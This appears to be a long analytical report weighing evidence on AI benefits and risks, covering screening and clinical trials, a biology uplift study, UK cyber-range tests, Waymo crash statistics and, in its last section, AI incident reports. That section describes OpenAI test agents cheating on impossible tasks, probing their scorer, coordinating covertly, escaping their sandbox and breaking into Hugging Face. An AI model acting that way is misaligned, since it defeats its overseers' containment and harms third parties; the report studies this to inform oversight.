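In Sweden's breast-screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this with a system in which AI decides whether one or two radiologists read each image and helps them spot signs of cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women randomly assigned between April 2021 and December 2022.

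Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44 percent less reading, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some would never have made them ill. The panel thinks most of the extra cancers were worth finding, since they were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

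A stricter test is the number of interval cancers, which are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women against 93, given the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so AI could have had any effect from a 35 percent cut in interval cancers to an 18 percent rise. The trial was designed to show that AI was at most 20 percent worse, and it did, but it did not show that AI was better. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* therefore overstates the result by reporting a 12 percent reduction as a finding.

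Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the increase came about because screening found more cancers. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have reached 78.4 percent. False alarms were equally common in both groups.

If a programme that screens 100,000 women a year adopted AI one year earlier, then on these figures radiologists would find about 140 more cancers that year. There would be about 21 fewer interval cancers, though the result is compatible with anything from 62 fewer to 32 more. Doctors would otherwise have found the remaining extra cancers later or not at all.

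These results count cancers rather than deaths. If one in twenty of the 140 women survived because of the earlier diagnosis, the extra year would save seven lives. If only one in a hundred did, the extra year would save one or two. Estimating the harm from waiting requires knowing that fraction, which has to come from other research.

Even the increase in detection took a very large sample to establish. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives an interim result for the first 80,033 women of 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that chance could still have explained. AJMC (2026), an American health-care publication, adds that the trial covered one country and one round of screening, and that less experienced radiologists might get different results. AI would also save less work in countries where only one radiologist reads each image.

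### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years of training and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to read a red warning before continuing but can reject the advice.

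*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI support tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. When staff later telephoned patients, 3.8 percent of the AI group and 4.3 percent of the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

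There are two reasons to be careful with the error figures. The research team came mainly from Penda and OpenAI. The physicians also judged care from clinicians' notes, so a tool that prompts fuller notes could make the care look better than it was.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial of an almost identical version, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They gave the tool to 52 clinical officers, chosen at random, and withheld it from 51. Together, the officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and being harmed by a missed diagnosis.

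Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The raw and adjusted results can differ in direction because some clinics supplied more patients to one group than to the other. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other.

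The officers' notes did improve. The odds that reviewers would find the treatment plan appropriate were 1.7 times as high with AI. Reviewers also examined 1,000 red warnings and rated 92 percent of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4 percent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice completely in only a fifth of these cases. The tool might do more good if they followed it more often, but an estimate of total risk should be based on its effect in actual use.

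Penda handles roughly 400,000 visits a year. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 of them. The randomised trial's best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, or about 2,000 fewer a year, with a range from 5,200 fewer to 400 more. Counting every prevented error as a prevented harm would therefore overstate the benefit of adopting the tool a year earlier, probably by a factor of about ten.

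It is not yet known whether the tool saves lives. Six patients died during the trial, and reviewers linked none of the deaths to the tool. The AI group had 14 hospital admissions and deaths combined, and the other group had 17, far too few for a comparison. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, co-author Bilal Mateen says a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Penda already had regular audits and peer review, so the tool may help more in clinics with lower standards.

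### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested one of the main early risks, that AI might help untrained people make biological weapons. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading language models without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

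Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 percent), and so did five in the internet group (6.6 percent). This is weak evidence that AI gave no help, because only nine people succeeded. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. With success rates this low, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

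Other results suggest a modest benefit. When Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (range 0.74 to 2.62). The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong answers on the harder tasks, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

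The trial could understate the danger from more skilled users, because participants had only four hours of training in using AI and 40 percent of the AI group never gave the models an image. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do the tasks separately, which could make the work look easier than it is and means that completing the sequence is still far from making a weapon.

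The trial's upper limit matters most for total risk. It means that AI models of mid-2025 probably did not make novices several times more likely to succeed. If the chance of a biological catastrophe caused by novices were 1 in 10,000 a year without AI (an invented figure), a factor of 1.4 would add 0.4 in 10,000 and a factor of 2.62 would add 1.6 in 10,000. The trial could not measure whether AI would lead more people to try, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst case for newer models, which may give better help.

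### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges and measures how far a model can get in an attack on them without human help. These tests have no control group, but they show what a model can do under fixed conditions, and AISI can repeat them on new models.

One range imitates a corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Another range, called Cooling Tower, includes industrial equipment. The first two rows of the table come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and the next three from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The last two come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), which covers a better-protected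 network called Zero Energy.

| Results published | Model | Simulated network | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Corporate, 32 steps | 3 of 10 attempts |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Industrial | None |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Corporate, 32 steps | 6 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Industrial | 3 of 10 attempts |
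| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Corporate, 32 steps | 3 of 10 attempts |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Corporate, hardened | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Corporate, hardened | Every completed run |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 7 to 65 percent, and six in ten with 26 to 88 percent. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally capable, a gap of this size would still appear more than a third of the time. The case for rapid progress is stronger when the industrial range and Zero Energy are included. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the industrial range, so that failure is little evidence of how skilled it was with industrial controls.

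The first two ranges had no human defenders or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines and no deliberately planted way in. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

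Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-defended company. It had no security team, one of its standard protections was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards. It nonetheless regards the results as a minimum for what these models can do, because a bigger budget, better tools or human guidance could improve their performance. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He also cautions that the test does not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

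The American contractor Booz Allen tested AI models against real industrial controllers in an isolated copy of a factory with hundreds of devices. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models reached all eight of the company's goals, including control of a robotic arm. One run took just over 16 minutes to get from the first break-in to the controls that run production. Firewalls and monitoring slowed the models, and a person had to approve any physical action. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and chose the goals itself, and the list of goals reached doesn't show how often attacks succeeded. Still, the test weakens the argument that industrial equipment is safe because AI is unfamiliar with it.

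AISI's tests mainly help estimate one of the four quantities in Murray and colleagues' formula for cyber damage, the chance of success, and only where nobody is defending the network. A model might succeed in 60 percent of attempts on an undefended network. If defenders stop 90 percent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the rate falls to 6 percent, and if they stop 99 percent, it falls to 0.6 percent. Expected damage differs tenfold between these two cases, and the tests don't show which is more realistic.

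The tests also indicate roughly how many attempts attackers could afford. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, 1,000 attempts would cost $168,000 and would produce six successes at a success rate of 0.6 percent.

The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that on the 32-step range, models that anyone can download were about seven months behind the strongest models. AISI considers this gap weaker evidence than its results on shorter tasks because it comes from fewer scenarios. Defenders can also use these abilities. When AISI had several models examine its own live systems, they found critical flaws that nobody had noticed, and AISI has since fixed them. This case study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many attacks such checks would prevent.

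### From one trial to a total

When a result is not statistically significant, it is better to enter the best estimate with its whole range than to enter zero, so that the uncertainty carries through to the total. Entering zero would discard a probable benefit of five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients in the Penda trial and a probable increase in novices' success in the biology trial.

Rare harms are a bigger problem, because a trial can find none and still miss a rate that would matter across a whole health system. If an event never happens in n cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. Reviewers traced no serious harm to AI Consult among the 4,693 AI-group patients in the main analysis, so the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,560. At 400,000 visits a year, that would be around 250 patients harmed.

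A larger trial would lower that limit for harms that affect patients one at a time, but would do much less for common-cause failures, which affect all of them at once. Suppose that once every twenty years, on average, a bad update makes an AI assistant give dangerous advice everywhere for a day. A twelve-week trial has about a 1 percent chance of including such a day. Enrolling ten times as many patients would not change this, because they would all use the same model during the same twelve weeks.

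Both medical trials also kept people in charge. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and Penda's officers made every decision. The results apply to the early stages of a handover and can't show how safe a hospital would be if AI acted alone. Twelve weeks is too short to reveal whether clinicians lose skills by relying on AI.

The age of the evidence distorts the comparison between benefits and risks. MASAI began enrolling women in 2021 and reported its main outcome in 2026, partly because interval cancers take two years to appear. Penda's trial used a 2025 version of GPT-4o. AISI can test a new model within days or weeks, and the leading result on its ranges changed greatly between April and December 2026. An analyst who uses the latest figures from each side therefore compares attack abilities from late 2026 with a screening system from 2021 and a medical assistant from 2025. If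 medical AI has improved since then, this comparison makes AI look worse on balance than it is. Any improvement would have to be shown separately, because a newer model could also make errors that the older one did not.

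## Operating records from roads, hospitals, factories and grids

Operating records cover more time and more people than trials do. But nobody assigns the AI at random, so analysts have to find a fair comparison afterwards. The best comparison is between self-driving cars and human drivers, because the AI does the whole job of driving and millions of people still do the same job on the same streets.

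### How safe a car should be before people can buy it

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, estimates how many people would die if regulators waited for nearly perfect self-driving cars. It compares allowing sales once the cars are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Early sales saved more lives in the short term in most of the 500 scenarios examined, and in the long term in all of them, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports a difference of thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

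In one scenario, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 percent safer than human drivers. They are about 90 percent safer by 2035, and after 40 years they cover 80 percent of all miles. By 2070 they have prevented 1.1 million deaths. In another scenario, nearly perfect self-driving cars go on sale in 2040. Buyers adopt them in 30 years instead of 40, but the cars prevent only 580,000 deaths by 2070.

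A much simpler calculation gives almost the same ratio and shows where it comes from. Suppose 40,000 people a year would die on American roads without self-driving cars, and adoption and safety both change linearly between RAND's dates.

| Start of sales | Safety compared with human drivers | Years until 80% of miles | Deaths prevented by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10% safer, rising to 90% by 2035 | 40 | 840,000 |
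| 2020 | 10% more dangerous, improving to 90% safer by 2035 | 40 | 834,000 |
| 2020 | 10% safer, with no improvement | 40 | 96,000 |
| 2040 | 90% safer | 30 | 432,000 |
| 2025 | 90% safer | 30 | 864,000 |

Starting with slightly dangerous cars makes little difference, because few are on the road in the early years. Most of the benefit comes later, when good cars are common, so the argument for early sales depends on the cars becoming much safer. If they never improved, waiting until 2040 for better ones would save more than four times as many lives. The last row shows that a short wait could also save at least as many lives as it loses if it made buyers trust the cars more.

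RAND assumes that automated cars will improve because their software learns from driving, so more cars on the road would mean faster learning. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) explain that users of the model choose how fast the cars improve and spread, how much they change the demand for travel, whether owners can upgrade them, and how much safer ordinary cars become. The model calculates the resulting deaths but does not predict any of these inputs.

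Kalra also warned that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life over time. She thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND discloses that her husband was then president of a company developing self-driving vehicles, and says he had no influence on the work.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

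The first driverless cars to reach many people in the United States were taxis, which a company can restrict to streets it knows. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its taxis drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The numbers of crashes are calculated from the published rates and reductions.

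| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The count includes all crashes, whoever caused them. Three serious crashes are few, but enough to rule out a small benefit. Allowing for luck, the true figure for the same distance could be as high as about nine, which is still 85 percent below the 58 expected.

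The company took the crash figures for human drivers from police reports and adjusted them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It left out freeways, where its cars have driven too little for a comparison. It also raised the human rate for injury crashes, assuming that 32 percent of them go unreported. Without that adjustment the reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82. It didn't adjust the human rates for crashes that set off airbags or caused serious injuries, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are.

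Waymo's safety benefit varies from city to city, mainly because the injury rate for human drivers does. Waymo's rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 71 percent in Phoenix and 90 percent in San Francisco. A national average would hide this variation. It would also be a poor guide to a snowy city, because none of the five cities in the data gets much snow.

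Waymo's cars avoid some kinds of crash much better than others. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, and 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93. The difference was smaller for rear-end crashes, at 88 compared with 169, perhaps because a careful car can avoid hitting other vehicles more easily than it can keep them from hitting it.

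Waymo's staff did most of this research, which is a reason for caution. Their latest peer-reviewed comparison covers 56.7 million miles, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that it found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. The newer figures use the same methods on more miles. The crash counts come from reports that companies must file with the federal road-safety regulator, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculations.

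*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety equipment, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference. However, Waymo worked on this study too, together with the insurer.

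*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files federal reports on driverless cars. It compares the cars' mix of crash types with that of human drivers, which requires no mileage data. Its results are consistent with the large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes in Waymo's research. They can't show that driverless cars in general crash less often, because a company's cars could have an unusual mix of crashes and still have a high rate of every type.

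The human comparison group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That group is right for estimating what happens when Waymo replaces average driving, but the benefit would be smaller if its passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober professional driver. Waymo says there are no public crash and mileage data for comparing it with such drivers across many kinds of crash.

Some Waymo cars travel with no one inside to be hurt, but this can't be the main reason its rate of injury crashes is 82 percent lower than that of human drivers. Crashes that open an airbag also fell by 82 percent, and airbags open whether or not anyone is on board. Cheap taxis might lead people to travel more, but at this lower injury rate, Waymo would increase the total number of injury crashes only if fewer than 18 percent of its miles replaced human driving.

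The record covers a company's whole operation, including remote staff whom the car can contact for advice in unusual situations. It also combines many software versions. More than a third of the miles come from the first half of 2026, so a fault that appeared in an update that spring would have had little time to affect the averages.

This is strong evidence that AI can do a dangerous job much better than people do now, as measured by injuries on city streets. RAND's debate over a 10 or a 90 percent threshold is therefore less pressing in these five areas, where the cars' injury record already lies between the two stricter standards. Showing the same for other companies, freeways or winter driving requires separate evidence.

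### What a record without accidents can prove

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate, because it has driven too few miles to tell whether a difference in deaths is more than luck. The formula for cumulative hazard gives the number of miles it would need. If the death rate is F per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−Fn). This chance falls to 5 percent when Fn is 3, so after n miles without a death, the 95 percent upper limit on the death rate is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three and which also gave the limit in the Penda trial.

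Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* applies this to the 2013 American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

A single death would raise the required distance from 275 million to about 435 million miles, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74. Waymo's total is close to the lower figure, but that alone doesn't show that its cars match the national death rate. The rule of three applies only to a record without deaths, and the national rate covers freeways, trucks and motorcycles as well as city streets.

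The 275-million-mile test would also fail many cars that are safer than human drivers. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5 percent chance of passing, one that is 10 percent safer has a 7 percent chance, and one that is 90 percent safer has a 74 percent chance. A regulator could allow a fixed number of deaths instead of none, but the test would then require far more miles. To have an 80 percent chance of showing that their cars cause 20 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, developers would have to drive them more than 11 billion miles. By the same formula, showing a 10 percent improvement would take about 51 billion miles.

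Nobody could therefore have verified before sales began that the cars met RAND's 10 percent threshold for deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would have to combine test drives with simulation and other methods, and that some uncertainty would remain when the cars went into public use. They recommended pilot projects and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

Injury rates are an imperfect substitute for death rates. A car might avoid nearly all ordinary collisions but still make a rare mistake that no human driver would make, such as failing to recognise an unusual object at high speed, so its injury record would look better than its death record. Waymo's larger reduction in the most serious category is some evidence that its cars don't follow this pattern, but it is based on only three crashes.

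We learn little from extra miles about how often a bad update will disable every car at once. If a fleet has gone five years without such a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 a year, whether the fleet drove a million miles or a billion. The relevant exposure is how long the shared software has been in use and how many times the company has changed it.

### Medical software in everyday use

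Several years can pass before anyone independent checks a hospital's AI, even though hospitals have many patients and detailed records, which should let them learn about it quickly. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, sold hundreds of American hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays.

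Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model gave warnings in 18 percent of all stays but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients flagged. When one patient with sepsis and one without were picked at random, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63 percent of the time. Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent, and chance alone would give 50 percent.

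This is an old result from one hospital system, and Epic has since revised the model. It still shows how a supplier's test results can fail to hold at a new hospital. A hospital could have found the problem from its own records before any doctor saw a warning.

Recalls offer a broader but cruder record. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by late 2024. Sixty of them (6 percent) had been recalled, 182 times in total. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The FDA authorises many devices without a trial in patients because they resemble an earlier product, and the researchers suspect that this leads to early recalls.

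The 6 percent is a recall rate, not an accident rate. A company may recall a device for a fault that hurt nobody, and a device that hasn't been recalled may have faults that nobody has looked for. Newer devices have also had less time to fail. The timing of the recalls is more informative, since it fits the expectation that errors are most common soon after a handover.

### Whether doctors lose their skill

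During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how Polish doctors who regularly used such a system performed when it was off.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the study covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres and 1,443 examinations without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent in the three months afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Because the study was a before-and-after comparison, a change in the season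 or in the kind of patients could explain some of the drop. The researchers adjusted for several differences and still found a decline.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that did not find deskilling. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori also worked on the study that did find deskilling, so the disagreement is not between rival research groups.

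| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Their unadjusted detection rate was also higher after the AI was removed than at the start, but this improvement almost disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients, who were older and more often had symptoms in the last phase.

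Pedersen and colleagues designed the trial to detect improvement, and it could have missed a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The two studies also used different measures of success. Together they make a loss of skill plausible but don't show that it is typical, and neither lasted long enough to show the effect of ten years of AI use.

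Even a real loss of skill might not show in a hospital's averages. Suppose AI raises detection by 4 percentage points when it is on, but doctors who have come to rely on it detect 6 points less than they used to when it is off. If AI is available for 99 percent of examinations, average detection still rises by 3.9 points. The loss appears only during an outage, when detection is worse than before the hospital bought the system. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing measurable from AI, so for doctors like them even a small loss of skill would outweigh the benefit.

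### Factories that get worse before they get better

The best evidence on factories concerns productivity. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang and colleagues, 2025) used US Census Bureau data on tens of thousands of manufacturers in 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted AI became less productive at first, by 1.33 percentage points on average. The estimated loss rose to around 60 points when the researchers corrected for firms being more likely to adopt AI if they expect to gain from it. Because the larger estimate depends heavily on the correction's assumptions, the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

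Older firms lost the most. Nearly a third of their loss came from a decline in established management practices, such as monitoring performance measures. Over a longer period, early adopters grew faster than similar firms. Economists call this pattern of early losses followed by growth a J-curve. Some of the difference in growth may come from counting only firms that survived the first few years.

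Lower productivity doesn't necessarily mean more danger, since a factory can slow down because its managers are being careful. But if safety follows a similar curve, the timing of an evaluation matters a lot. Suppose accidents rise by 20 percent in the first year after a handover and then stay 10 percent below the old level. The later reduction offsets the initial rise by the end of the third year. A manager who judges the system after one year will reject it, and one who replaces it with a new model every two years will never break even on accidents.

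AI has also controlled machinery directly. In early 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days, and the plant later adopted it for regular use. The trial showed that AI can control a column, but it was weak evidence of safety, since 35 days without a failure are compatible with an average of one failure every 12 days.

### What AI controls in grids and water works

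Power grids are highly automated, but most of that automation isn't AI. Conventional control systems, for example, adjust power plants every few seconds according to fixed rules. AI still mostly forecasts demand and advises dispatchers, as in the first stage of the handover. Zhang and colleagues knew of no dispatch agents used outside simulators.

Water utilities use AI to forecast demand, look for leaks and decide which pipes to repair first. Some also let software adjust pumps or treatment within set limits. It can be hard to tell how much of this is AI, because suppliers use the term for both learned models and conventional controllers with a forecasting program attached.

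In December 2025, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies and their partners issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advised operators of industrial equipment to keep people responsible for safety decisions, to keep a way of working without the AI, and not to let language models make safety decisions. The guidance doesn't show how many operators follow it.

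| Setting | What AI does in 2026 | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Taxis in parts of five American urban areas | Drives the car | AI, with remote staff it can ask |
| Hospitals | Marks suspicious images, warns of illness, suggests treatment | Doctors and nurses, in most uses |
| Factories | Inspects products, predicts breakdowns; controls a few processes | Mostly people and conventional controllers |
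| Power grids | Forecasts demand and recommends actions | Dispatchers and conventional controllers |
| Water works | Forecasts demand and finds leaks; adjusts some equipment | Mostly people and conventional controllers |

A good safety record for an AI tool in a control room is mostly a record of people using its advice, so it doesn't show how often that advice would have caused harm if nobody had checked it. Operators could find out by logging every recommendation a dispatcher rejects and running it through a simulator. If dispatchers reject one recommendation in 200 and a tenth of those would have cut off customers, the tool acting alone would cause such an outage about once in 2,000 decisions, plus any outages from recommendations that dispatchers now accept by mistake.

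### How far the car record carries over

Three things make it possible to judge Waymo's safety. A crash is usually obvious within seconds, so faults show up quickly. Human drivers in the same areas would have had more than 1,000 injury crashes over the distance Waymo has driven, which is enough to measure a difference without waiting for many deaths. Police records also provide a crash rate for human drivers on the same streets.

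A power grid provides much less evidence than cars do. In the earlier example, a grid without AI had a hazard rate of 0.0015 a month for a week-long regional blackout, or about one in 56 years. By the rule of three, an AI system would have to run that grid for 167 years without such a blackout to show that it was no worse. Showing a 20 percent improvement would take almost 7,000 years, by the same formula that gives 11 billion miles for cars.

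Combining the records of 100 similar grids would cut the 167 years to 20 months, but only if the grids fail independently. If they all run the same AI model, the combined records still cover only 20 months of experience with that model. They would probably miss a shared fault that appears once in ten years, and shared faults would do the most damage.

Grid operators can count small events such as local outages, overloaded lines and shortages of reserve power. They can use these counts to tell within months whether an AI system handles ordinary days well. But small events are weaker evidence about a regional blackout than minor crashes are about fatal ones, because a blackout often requires several unusual conditions at once. An AI that runs equipment closer to its limits could even reduce the number of small problems while leaving less margin for a large one.

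Pandemic risk is even harder to measure. A biological attack made possible by AI might come years after the model's release, and investigators might never learn that the attackers had used it. There have been too few biological attacks to estimate how often they would happen without AI, and there is no series of small pandemics from which to measure an improvement. A decade without a pandemic would rule out only a hazard above about 30 percent a year.

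The car record applies best to hospital tasks that thousands of patients undergo each day, where doctors learn the outcome soon and hospitals know how well they did before AI. A hospital group could copy Waymo's method by publishing how many patients each version of a system treated, their outcomes, and the outcomes of similar patients treated without it. Waymo's record also supports starting in a few places, since its cars could have driven far worse than people in one city without endangering the rest of the country. Within a few years, such records can replace guesses about the routine harms of a handover with measurements. They add much less to estimates of the risk of catastrophe, because the absence of one so far is compatible with a wide range of probabilities.

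## Incident reports and near misses

Investigators can reconstruct a single failure to learn details that don't appear in averages, such as which alarm somebody ignored and what stopped the damage. Three incidents from June and July 2026 involved AI agents that went beyond their tasks. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 involved no AI, but it shows how far one fault can spread through shared software.

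### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had switched off some safeguards and tried to seal the agents off from the internet and from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the company launched tens of thousands of agents and gave some of them impossible tasks by mistake, and that these agents began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found each other through an internal service for installing software, which they used as a message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

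The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to cheat that would have succeeded, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up that check.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

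OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the internal service, responders found that the agents had taken control of it. The company closed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different weakness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

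Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to the blogger Dubach's summary of the company's timeline. Many of the agents had already stopped on 12 July, and METR does not know why. OpenAI did not link the attack to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public, when the two companies' investigations found the same stolen credentials.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. They analysed these largely with AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI decided which dates they could examine and could remove confidential details. The investigators did not check OpenAI's account of the damage.

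### The Medicare statistics portal

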